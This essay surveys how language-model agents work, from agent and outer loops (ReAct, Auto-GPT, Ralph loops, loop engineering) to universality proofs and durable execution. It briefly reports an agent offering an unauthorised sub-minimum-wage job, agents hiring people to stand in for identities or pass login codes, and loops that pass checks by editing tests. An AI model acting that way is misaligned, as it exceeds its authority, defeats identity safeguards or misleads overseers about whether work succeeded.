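Aggarwal and Welleck also entered the Gemini Flash agent from their comparison of clicking and text commands in four competitions in embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. Only the purpose-built screens changed from one competition to the next:

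| Competition | Task | Place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan to touch, such as a drawer handle | 1st |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd |
| DialNav | Find a destination by asking a guide | 3rd |
| VLNVerse | Follow directions through a 3D scene | 6th |

One general agent did well against other entries in all four competitions, but its winning score in OpenSUN3D was only 25.9 out of 100 on the main measure, against 21.5 for the best rival. Specialised models inside the software also did part of the work. For example, when the agent clicked on an object in a video, another model traced the object's outline and followed it from frame to frame. The competitions used scans, videos and simulated scenes rather than physical robots.

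Reaction time is one limit on this approach. The Qwen model took an average of about 400 milliseconds to write an action, and an object moving at one metre per second travels 40 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable for handling a box on a table but too long for catching a ball. The model also received a new image only once a second, so it could be slow to detect that something had slipped.

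Each additional motor makes the delay worse because it adds numbers to the text. Suppose the two arms have 14 motors in total and a humanoid robot has 42. If the writing time grew in proportion, an action would take 1.2 seconds to write instead of 0.4, longer than the gap between images. Aggarwal and Welleck accept that robots with many motors will need a more compact format, and perhaps different tokens. An action can also cover a longer movement, which gives the model more time to write the next one, but the robot then moves for longer on old information.

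Simulations also leave out uncertain sensor readings, inaccurate movements, wear and consequences that can't be undone, as Zhu and Cai point out. If a simulated arm crushes a gift box, the simulation can be restarted with a new one.

### Identity, ownership and legal responsibility

All of these routes also require authority that the model can't give itself by producing text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms check who may use them, so even a very persuasive AI may never reach the people it is supposed to persuade.

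Hired people can weaken identity checks. Mehta and Deshkumar found that four of the 303 tasks on RentAHuman paid people to stand in for someone else's identity, at a median of $60 an hour. Another task offered $60 for help with a one-time login code. An agent that can't pass an identity check might pay someone who can, though the account may then be in that person's name.

Who owns the account matters even when everybody is honest. Andon Labs had given its agent, Luna, the authority to sell goods in a shop. In June, two doctors went there to buy mugs and found the agent offline. According to The Next Web, the employee on duty couldn't take their cash or cards because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

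An agent also can't be a party to a contract, because it has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that when someone accepts a task an agent has posted, the other party to the contract has to be the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. Claudius, for example, had no authority to hire anyone when it offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

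Andon Labs avoids the uncertainty by formally employing the shop's workers itself and guaranteeing their pay. Luna had written an attendance policy and forgotten it. After the company reminded it of the policy, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the worker had an ordinary employer to hold responsible. A company can sign leases, hold bank accounts and be sued, whether a person or a model makes its daily decisions. According to JURIST, the legal position is unsettled on a marketplace, where the developer, the account owner and the platform may be three different businesses.

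## What feeding outputs back as inputs adds

When Claude aligned a laser, the harness fed what the camera showed back to Claude as input for the next adjustment. Every token a model writes also becomes part of its input.

### Feedback from tokens and feedback from actions

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, write the token-level feedback as xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ‖ f(xₜ). Here xₜ is the text after t steps, f(xₜ) is the model's next token, and ‖ joins that token to the end of the text. Researchers call this autoregression. It lets a model build on its intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add those two numbers, which are now part of its input.

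A model can work out 408 this way, but it can't find out whether a file exists. For that, the harness has to run an action and append the result. The whole agent loop fits in six lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output has no tool call: return output
    context = context + result of running the tool call
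```

The third line hides all the token-level feedback, since the model may write thousands of tokens there before the harness does anything.

Suppose the owner of the invented online shop asks how many orders came in during November 2026, and the model has a tool that runs database queries. On the first turn the model writes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE month = 11`. The query fails because there is no `month` column, and the tool returns an error message that lists the existing columns, `id`, `customer`, `product` and `placed_at`. The harness appends this message to the model's input and runs the model again. On the second turn the model writes a query for orders whose `placed_at` value starts with `2026-11`, and the tool returns 212. On the third turn the model writes a sentence with that number and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

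The model was the same for both queries, and the second query is better because the context contained one more line. But the loop helps only with mistakes that show up in the results. For example, the 212 orders include duplicates from customers who pressed the button twice, and these produced no error message.

### ReAct

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this loop. Robotics researchers had already given a language model feedback from an environment. Yao and colleagues added "thoughts", pieces of text that stay in the context but change nothing in the environment. In the simulated house ALFWorld, the model might write that a desk lamp is probably on a desk or a shelf, then go and look there.

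They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and showed it between one and six worked examples instead of retraining it. For questions of fact, it had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. HotpotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia passages, and Fever has claims to check. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks:

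| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld figures come from the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across all six. Adding thoughts to actions helped in all four tests, while adding actions to thoughts helped on Fever but slightly hurt performance on HotpotQA.

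In a sample of HotpotQA answers, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only wrote thoughts, but none of ReAct's. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of ReAct's failures, and bad reasoning caused 47%, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's gains come from mixing thoughts with actions. In its experiments, success on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, also hurt performance. These results weaken the case for ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but not for the feedback loop, which today's models can use without worked examples.

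### A fixed model with a memory

Computer scientists have asked whether feedback is merely convenient or lets a model compute things it otherwise couldn't. Without outside memory, a model that always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens, for example, there are 10 to the power of 5,000,000 possible full windows. Because that number is finite, a run that goes on long enough must return to an earlier window and then repeat itself forever.

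A finite automaton can't check, for inputs of every length, whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. A Turing machine, which is a theoretical machine with a fixed set of rules and an endless tape, can do this. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one, moves left or right and changes state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape, so it can run any algorithm.

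In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an outside memory and made it simulate U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The memory is a table that stores a value under each name. Numbered entries hold the symbols on the tape, `i` holds the current position, and `op` holds the next prompt. Entries A to O each hold the prompt for one state.

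Suppose the machine is in state A at position 42, where the tape has a 0. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and go to state B. A small program takes the prompt from `op`, inserts the 0 from position 42 and sends it to the model. The prompt contains worked examples followed by the two possible outputs and a condition for choosing between them. The model has to return this:

```
op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1
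```

The program replaces `%[B]` with the stored prompt for state B and `%[i]` with 42. It then stores the 0 at position 42, raises `i` to 43 and begins the next cycle with B's prompt. The program stops when `op` contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans restricted the program to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do, so that the universality wouldn't come from the program alone. The proof then required checking 29 cases, because fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, and one state ignores the symbol. The model returned the right text in all 29 without being retrained, so it can carry out every step of any computation until the memory runs out. A table with 29 rows could have done the model's part just as well, though.

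### Lag systems

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, considered the pattern-matching program a weakness of that proof because the program did some of the work instead of the model. They removed both the program and the separate memory by changing where a new token goes.

Normally, a new token directly follows the text the model has just processed. The model can instead process the first few symbols of a long sequence, after which the software appends the output to the far end and moves the window forward by one symbol. The window eventually reaches everything the model writes, so the sequence serves as the memory.

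This makes the model a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols of a string, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. Take four symbols with a star on the third, and a set of rules that copy the first symbol to the end, with a star only if the second symbol has one:

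```
1   2   3*  4
2   3*  4   1
3*  4   1   2*
4   1   2*  3
```

After three steps the star has moved from the 3 to the 2, one place to the left. If the star marks the current position on a Turing machine's tape, these rules can move it left. Moving it right is much harder, because each rule reads only the start of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues do it by sending several markers around the string at different speeds until two of them meet in the right place.

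Their Lag system for U(15,2) has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put all the rules in a fixed prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested every rule and got the correct output each time. The proof depends on the sixteen rules that append two symbols instead of one, because without them every step would add one symbol and delete one, and the memory could never grow beyond the length of the input.

Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", which is slightly overstated because software still has to store a sequence of unlimited length, move the window and repeat the prompt. Ordinary chatbots also don't place their tokens this way. A later paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), proves that a fixed transformer (the design behind most language models) with limited numerical precision is not universal, but that an agent built from such transformers, with memory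 and simple tools, is.

### What universality leaves out

The formulas in the 2024 proof show that a universal system can be very inefficient. On a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n calls to the model and an ordinary right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to move left and 980,400 to move right. At one call per second, the right move would take more than 11 days.

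The proofs also hold only if the model applies every rule correctly every time. A model that made one mistake in 10,000 calls would make about 98 during that one step. Schuurmans found the 2023 version brittle. It didn't work with every model he tried, and he couldn't get reliable results from conditions with an "else" branch. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates the result with explicit assumptions, including a memory that grows with the input and conditions on how the agent retrieves stored information.

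Few tests measure whether models can follow such rules for many steps. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one based on tag systems, which are closely related to Lag systems. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines by Large Language Models* (November 2026) reported finding no other benchmark that used Turing machines or anything similar.

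A universal machine can run any program, but someone has to supply the right one. Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture, which they call extreme, that an untrained model with random values is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality can't be what makes a trained model useful, since an untrained model that produces gibberish has it too.

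Finally, a Turing machine works only with what is on its tape. If someone has written 2,000 orders there, it can compute anything computable about them, but it can't look up today's orders or refund one. The theorems therefore don't establish which outside systems a model can reach or what it is authorized to do.

### Is the context window RAM or registers?

Agent developers often compare an agent to a computer. The model is the processor, the context window is the working memory (RAM), and files and databases are the disk. Tools correspond to device drivers, and the harness runs the program that ties the parts together. The comparison explains why an agent working on a long task writes notes to a file, which can hold information that doesn't fit in its limited working memory.

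One objection is that the window is less like RAM than like a processor's registers, the few slots whose contents the processor can use directly. A processor has to load data from RAM before calculating with it, just as a harness has to load a file into the window before the model can use it. Schuurmans's design fits this comparison, since he describes the outside memory, not the window, as RAM.

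The objection is right about access but less convincing about size. Thirty-two registers of eight bytes hold 256 bytes, so a processor with nothing else would be little more than a calculator. A million tokens, at about 17 bits each, hold roughly two megabytes. A model can do a lot of useful work within that, which may be one reason people used language models for years before building elaborate memory systems around them.

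A language model is less reliable than a computer's processor. Adding two numbers has one correct result, and a chip gets it right practically every time. A request like "summarise this report" has many acceptable results, and a model sometimes produces a bad one. Programmers can chain together millions of operations on a chip because each is so dependable. Computers also have hardware that can stop a processor from running data as if it were code. In a context window, instructions and data are both text, and attackers exploit this with prompt injection.

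### Models that call themselves

A long input can stay outside the model's limited context window. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the harness stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and first few words, and writes code to examine the rest. That code can also call a model on any piece of the input.

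To find the most common type among thousands of customer questions, the program can loop over them, ask a model to label each one and count the labels in ordinary code. Only the beginning of the code's printed output goes back into the main model's context window. The feedback loop ends when the code stores an answer in a variable called `Final`.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces. CodeQA has questions about software projects, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every entry in a list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires considering nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100:

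| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising whenever the window fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input as a variable, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input as a variable, with calls on pieces | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents total 6 to 11 million tokens and its context window held only 272,000. The summarising agent might have scored higher if it had not used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write its summaries.

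Most of the gain on the first two tests came from keeping the input out of the context window, which doesn't require recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that received the input as a file, scored 64.0 and 94.0 on them, slightly better than the recursive system. Calling a model on pieces of the input mattered for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where code alone can't classify each entry by question type. The inputs for OOLONG-Pairs were only 32,000 tokens long, so a lack of space in the context window didn't cause GPT-5's near-zero score.

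Zhang and colleagues also let the called models make recursive calls. With three levels of calls, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and more levels gave it more chances to make them.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the work with two other models and found recursion less helpful. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself and 60.0 with recursion. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0 to 42.1, but Wang noted that in an early run that scored zero, the model had found the answers and written them in the wrong format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting.

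Recursion also made DeepSeek slower and less accurate on an easy search task. Without recursion, it found a number hidden in a long text every time, in an average of 3.6 seconds. With two levels of recursion, it succeeded 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. When asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, it once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a hundredfold slowdown.

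Recursion also has theoretical support. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that any computable problem can be split so that each part needs exponentially less context than one continuous text would. They also prove that summarising a single text can't match this. As with the Turing machine results, the model may not find a good way to split a problem even when one exists.

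The other 2026 paper by members of this group gives another reason to keep some outputs out of the model's context. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), a recursive model starts a fresh context for each inner step and passes back only the answer. A model that writes everything in one text keeps all the earlier steps in its context, and in training it may learn a shortcut, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer. In the experiments, models trained on one continuous text did well on problems like those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer. The recursive models stayed accurate because their contexts left out the misleading text.

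### A password that the model can only guess

A thought experiment from the time of GPT-4 separates the kinds of feedback. Someone makes up a random password and gives a model the password's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version of it. The hash is easy to compute from the password, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the password from the hash. The prompt ends where the password should come next.

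A person at the same keyboard could run a program that tries every possibility, or offer the author $5 to reveal the password. The model has to give the answer in its next tokens, so it can only guess. Some people object that the test is unfair, because predicting text never includes a pause to find things out, and training doesn't reward a model for trying. Others reply that the example is meant to show this, since the person succeeds by acting before answering. The bare model fails at this task however good its predictions are, and both sides largely agree on that. The open question is what happens when the system around the model changes.

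Suppose the password has eight digits, which allows 100 million possibilities. If the model may write before it answers, it can in principle compute hashes one token at a time. If each hash takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, trying every password would take a trillion tokens, or a million context windows of a million tokens each. With an agent loop and a tool that runs code, the model can write a few lines of code instead. At a million attempts per second, the program finishes in under two minutes, and the harness returns the password as text.

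The program also fails if the password is longer. Trying every combination of twelve letters and digits would take about 10,000 years, even at ten billion attempts per second. The $5 offer is then the better plan, but the agent needs a way to contact the author and an account to pay from, and the author has to accept.

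## Loops that run without a person prompting each step

An agent loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. Normally a person then reads the reply and types the next request. An outer loop is a program that starts agent loops repeatedly without waiting for a person, whether on a schedule, after an event or until the work reaches a goal. Developers were building such programs within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023.

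### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The investor Yohei Nakajima wanted GPT-4 to run a company by itself. According to Fortune (2023), a friend who saw his prototype on Twitter named it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence. Nakajima then realised that it worked better as a task manager than as a startup founder. BabyAGI runs in a loop that creates tasks, carries them out and ranks them (Belcic and Stryker, *What is BabyAGI?*).

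Suppose a program has the objective of opening a shop that sells mugs, and its task list contains one task, "plan the launch". The program sends this task to the model and stores the answer in a database that it can search by meaning. It then sends the model the objective and the answer and asks for new tasks, and the model might add "compare suppliers" and "choose a name". The program asks the model to put the list in order, takes the top task and begins again, so nobody has to type anything after the objective.

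Fortune adds that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, although other developers soon worked on adding that ability. The original could presumably complete the task "email three suppliers" by writing three emails without sending them.

Auto-GPT, by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards, could browse the web and use other tools. New Atlas' *The insane promise* reports that at each step it showed the user its reasoning, an updated plan, criticism of its own work and a proposed next action. The user could approve each action or turn off the approval step. In a trial described on the blog Thought Eddies, Auto-GPT researched investments by searching for the state of the financial market, then for the best-performing stocks. It downloaded a *Forbes* article and then kept trying to download it again, even after the user told it to look for mutual funds instead.

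Auto-GPT became the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but thezvi wrote that April in *On AutoGPT* that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then qualified this slightly by noting that some people had found it useful for market research. It tended to stray from its task, repeat itself or leave things half-finished. thezvi expected rapid improvement and thought the repetition would be easy to fix. thezvi also welcomed these early agents, reasoning that people would turn models into agents sooner or later, and that weak agents would give some warning of what stronger ones might do.

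Others expected more from the loop itself. One forecast from that spring was that such loops would very likely make the models inside them much more capable, because they added planning and a memory of past tasks. The forecast also predicted an internet full of bots within a year. Part of the reasoning was that the first versions had been easy to build. BabyAGI had taken about three days, and GPT-4 had written the code.

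After reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 came out, the same forecaster judged that progress had been a bit slower than expected. Models did not reason well step by step until developers trained them specifically to do so, apparently because people seldom write down all their steps. Agents also read web pages poorly until they could work from images, and companies put more effort into improving models than into improving agents. The loop was as easy to build as the forecast assumed, but much of the skill that agents lacked had to come from training.

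Some early users noticed that both programs drifted off the subject on tasks that the same models had handled well in a chat, such as writing book chapters from an outline. In the chat, a person had been correcting the model at every turn, and the loop removed those corrections.

### One prompt, many fresh starts

In July 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a far simpler outer loop. He called it "Ralph Wiggum", after a character in *The Simpsons*. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, quote its purest form, which fits on one line:

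```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The first part makes the shell repeat the rest forever. `cat` prints the file `PROMPT.md`, and the pipe passes that text to the coding agent Claude Code as its request. When the agent finishes, the shell starts it again with the same text and an empty context window. Here is an invented example of such a prompt: "Read `PLAN.md`, do the first unfinished item, run the tests, tick the item off and stop."

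Although the prompt never changes, each run does something different because the previous run changed the files. The model needs no memory of its own for this. The files correspond to the outside memory in Schuurmans's Turing machine, and the shell corresponds to the small program that repeatedly called the model.

Splitting a job into separate runs gets around the context limit because the limit applies to each run, not to the whole project. Suppose a job takes 2,500 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of five million. In one continuous run, a million-token window would be full after 500 turns. If the job is split into 25 runs of 100 turns, each run needs only 200,000 tokens, plus whatever it has to read to get started.

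Fresh starts also reduce repeated processing. In a continuous run with a large enough context window, the harness would resend an average of 2.5 million tokens on each of the 2,500 turns, or 6.25 billion in all. With 25 fresh starts, it would resend an average of 100,000 tokens per turn, or 250 million in all. Caching would reduce the computation in both cases.

Anything a run doesn't write to a file is lost. If an agent spends an hour finding out that a library has a bug and records only "item 4 not finished", the next agent may spend another hour rediscovering it. The one-line version also doesn't stop when the plan is complete. The shell keeps starting agents that have nothing to do until someone interrupts it or the money runs out.

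Companies soon built this kind of repetition into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code added its `/loop` command, which repeats a task, in March 2026. OpenAI's Codex added goals with completion conditions that software can check in April, and Claude Code and other harnesses added `/goal` commands in May. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends `/goal` for work that fits in one context window, with a fast model checking the transcript to see whether the agent has met the condition. For longer work, it recommends Huntley's fresh starts.

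The practice got its name in June 2026. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted Claude and that his job was "to write loops". On 7 June Peter Steinberger, the author of the agent OpenClaw, published a post telling other developers to do the same, which had more than eight million views by mid-July. The software engineer Addy Osmani also wrote a blog post on 7 June, in which he called the practice "loop engineering" and defined it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent".

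Osmani later sorted loops by how much the developer hands over to the software. At the least autonomous level, the developer reviews every turn. The developer can then let the software decide when the work is finished, then when to start it, and finally what the request should be. Auto-GPT had begun at the most autonomous level, by letting the model choose its own next task.

### Repairing a failing nightly test

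A person who types each request also notices when something needs doing, remembers what has already failed, checks the result, tracks spending and decides when to stop. An outer loop needs a part for each of these jobs. Lulla and colleagues found that practitioners largely agree on the parts, though much of that agreement comes from several sources building on Osmani's posts.

Suppose our online shop runs its tests every night at 00:02, and one called `test_duplicates` has started to fail. The test places two identical orders, one dated five minutes ago and one dated now, and checks that the shop's software reports them as duplicates. It passes whenever a developer runs it in the morning.

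The failed run triggers the loop. The goal is for `test_duplicates` to pass with the clock at 00:02, along with every other test. The verifier is a script that the agent can't edit. It applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project, sets the clock to 00:02 and runs all the tests.

The agent starts at 00:06 and runs the failing test, which passes. It guesses that the database was slow and makes the software wait longer for it, but the verifier still reports a failure. In the second round, a new agent reads what happened and tries the test at different clock times. It fails only in the first five minutes after midnight, when the two orders have different dates, because the shop's code compares dates. The agent makes the code look for orders placed within ten minutes of each other. That repairs the test but breaks another one. The state file now looks like this:

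```
GOAL     test_duplicates passes at 00:02; all other tests pass
LIMITS   do not edit tests; stop after 6 rounds or 2,000,000 tokens
USED     2 rounds, 410,000 tokens

ROUND 1
  tried    longer wait for the database (undone)
  result   FAIL test_duplicates
  learned  passes at 00:06; waiting longer does not help

ROUND 2
  tried    find duplicates by time (10 minutes), not by date (kept)
  result   PASS test_duplicates
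           FAIL test_refund_report (expects a date)
  learned  the old code failed only from 00:00 to 00:05

NEXT     make the refund report accept a time
```

Without this file, the second agent would probably have run the test, seen it pass and blamed the database again. A third agent can use the file to go straight to the refund report.

The choice of verifier matters even more. If the script had only rerun the test at 00:10, it would have approved the first round's useless change. Macedo advises confirming that a check fails before the repair and passes after it. A rerun at 00:10 would pass both times, which would show that it doesn't test the repair.

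An agent can also pass a check without solving the problem, for instance by changing the test so that it always passes. This is why the agent is not allowed to edit the tests. The newsletter writer André Lindenberg says a loop "satisfies the gate you wrote", which may not be what the developer wanted.

Not every task has such a clear check. Macedo ranks checks by how far a loop can rely on them unattended. Checks with a fixed answer, such as whether a command reports success, rank first, and rules, such as a required format, rank second. Real-world results, such as a customer's response, are third because they are trustworthy but slow. A second model's opinion is fourth, and a person's approval, which Macedo counts as supervision rather than automatic checking, is last. When a model grades its own work, the grades can rise without the work improving. Macedo considers a goal such as writing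 a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize unsuitable for a loop because it has no reproducible check.

The stop condition has to cover more than success. Macedo recommends naming every way a loop can end. In the test repair, there might be nothing to do because someone fixed the bug in the meantime. The loop might also be blocked because it needs a password it doesn't have, stall after two rounds without progress, or use up its six rounds. None of these should count as success, or the owner will wake up to a report that the test is fixed when it still fails.

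The budget limits the damage when the other parts fail. In one report that Lulla and colleagues cite, a loop for repairing failed builds used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. Macedo suggests dividing the cost by the number of changes that survive checking. Eight million tokens would come to 200,000 per repair if forty repairs survived, but eight million if only one did.

The last part is a rule for when to involve a person. If the third round passes, the loop opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject. If the loop stalls, it sends the state file to a developer instead. One community guide suggests starting with loops that only report what they find, and letting them work unattended once the verifier has proved reliable. But developers told the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz that nightly loops can open more pull requests than a team can review, and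 approval then becomes a "rubber stamp".

### Always-on agents

The test-repair loop ends when its one job is done. Other products offer an agent that stays available for months and looks for work. OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called dots, on 29 September 2026. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

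The model in such a system runs only when an event wakes the agent. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that the agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while asleep. Once awake, it runs an ordinary agent loop, saves what happened and goes back to sleep. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". The stored data persists between runs, and the software loads it each time the agent wakes.

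Anthropic lists five parts around the agent loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Suppose a supplier emails the shop that a delivery of mugs will be late, and the mail service reports the email twice. If each report started the agent directly, two runs could begin at once and both might write to the same customers. A crash could also lose the email. With an event inbox, the mail service only adds an entry to a stored list. A separate worker program takes entries from the list, drops the duplicate and starts one run.

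The agent reads the email and needs to check tomorrow whether the supplier has given a new date, so it sets a timer. The timer has to be a stored entry too. Cloudflare notes that its schedules survive a restart, whereas a timer inside a running program is lost when the program stops. The agent also saves a note about the delay to its memory, because tomorrow's run will start with a new context.

Permissions determine what the agent may do while nobody is watching. The shop's agent might be free to read orders but need the owner's approval for refunds. OpenAI similarly limits dots to read-only tools when they look through a user's apps in the background. The outbox, which carries the agent's work to people, could hold the apology to customers until the owner has read it.

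Anthropic attributes the recent revival of always-on agents to models with better judgement and to falling costs. It reports that the cost of solving a task on one long coding benchmark fell by 78% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that typical work became 40% cheaper. These figures come from the company that sells the models, but cost matters for an agent that may run many times a day and find nothing to do. Developers also no longer have to build all the parts themselves. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* includes stored state, memory, permissions and scheduled runs.

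### Surviving a crash

A task that takes weeks will probably outlast the computer process that started it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes an agent that keeps a factory supplied with parts. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. A server may well restart during that time.

Under durable execution, the software that runs the agent records the result of every step that involves the outside world. The record might look like this halfway through (the details are invented):

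```
1  ask the model what to do   -> get quotes
2  get quotes                 -> A: EUR 4.10, B: EUR 3.95
3  ask the model what to do   -> choose B, ask the manager
4  ask the manager            -> approved
5  ask the model what to do   -> order 500 from B
6  place the order            -> (no result recorded)
```

If the server crashes at this point, another machine starts the same program from the beginning, but at each step it first looks for a recorded result. It finds one for each of the first five steps, so it gets back to step 6 within moments, without contacting the model, the suppliers or the manager again. Recording the model's answers saves money and keeps the task consistent. If the program queried the model again at step 3, the answer might be supplier A, whose price the manager never approved.

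Step 6 is harder because the order may have reached the supplier just before the crash, and the record doesn't show whether it did. morling.dev, a software blog, explains that durable execution doesn't repeat steps that have already succeeded, but this is true only if the system recorded the success in time. tamirdresher (2026), in *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents*, warns that steps in Microsoft's version run "at least once, not exactly once". The remedy is to attach the same identifier to every attempt at an order, so that the receiving system can reject duplicates. The shop needed the same protection when a crash could have led it to issue 17 refunds twice.

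Some coding agents keep a similar record. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses. One of them, OpenHands, bases its conversation on a stored log of events.

After an interruption, Huntley's loop gives a new agent the same prompt and lets it work out from the files what to do next, whereas durable execution returns the old agent to the exact point where it stopped. A fresh start is good enough for code because a developer can throw away a half-finished change, but an order for 500 parts is harder to undo. With either method, the agent still has to check that the old plan makes sense, since the supplier may have raised its price while the agent was waiting.

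### A scheduled job under a new name?

Many developers think loop engineering is nothing new. One developer whose response Lulla and colleagues reviewed called loops "a renamed cron job", referring to the Unix program that starts other programs at set times. Orosz collected about 210 replies from practitioners and concluded that most of their concrete examples were scheduled jobs or reactions to events, carried out by a more capable agent. Some developers also suspected AI companies of promoting a practice that uses a lot of tokens.

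Macedo replies that a process is a loop only if the result of one round changes the next. An agent that emails the owner a sales summary every morning is a scheduled job by this rule, since Tuesday's summary would be the same whatever Monday's contained. The test repair is a loop because the second agent stopped blaming the database after reading that waiting longer had not helped.

This rule separates loops from simple scheduled jobs, but it doesn't make them new. A thermostat also uses the result of its last action to choose the next. Macedo traces the idea to earlier work on computer systems that monitor and adjust themselves. One developer in Orosz's discussion made a better case for novelty, arguing that the agent running in the loop is unpredictable. A conventional script repairs a known fault the same way every time, so it hardly needs a separate verifier. An agent can attempt to repair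 a fault that nobody foresaw, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes in the repair.

The term "loop engineering" may not last. Orosz thought that `/loop` and `/goal` had already made the practice "as good as obsolete" for most developers. On 17 July, when the term was less than six weeks old, Steinberger asked whether everyone had moved on to "graphs", meaning several connected loops. Within hours, another developer had published an article declaring loop engineering dead.

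### How many projects use them

Lulla and colleagues looked for outer loops in 36,487 actively maintained open-source projects on GitHub. In August 2026 they searched each project for files that start one of eight coding agents automatically, and for signs of regular agent activity in the history of certain files. They then inspected 256 candidates for evidence that an agent had really run. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a workflow for sorting bug reports, but the agent had not started in any of the runs they examined.

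They confirmed loops in 217 projects, or 0.59%. In 180 of them, the main trigger was an event in the project, usually a new pull request that the agent then reviewed. Another 21 ran mainly on a schedule, 15 used both events and a schedule, and one had run until its workflow broke.

Many of these would probably not be loops by Macedo's rule, because a review of one pull request usually has no effect on the review of the next. Lulla and colleagues required only that the agent start without a person. They noted state carried between runs in just 35 of the 256 projects they inspected. Results can also pass between runs without a state file, for example when a developer changes the code after a review and the change starts a new review. The number of loops that meet Macedo's rule is therefore unclear.

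Macedo classified all 50 written loop designs in a public collection called the Loop Library. Half relied mainly on checks with a fixed answer and another fifth on rules, so 70% could check their results without asking a model or a person. Another 22% relied mainly on a model's opinion. Most designs (74%) specified the states in which the loop could end, but a person had to start 78% of the loops, and only 32% made much use of stored state.

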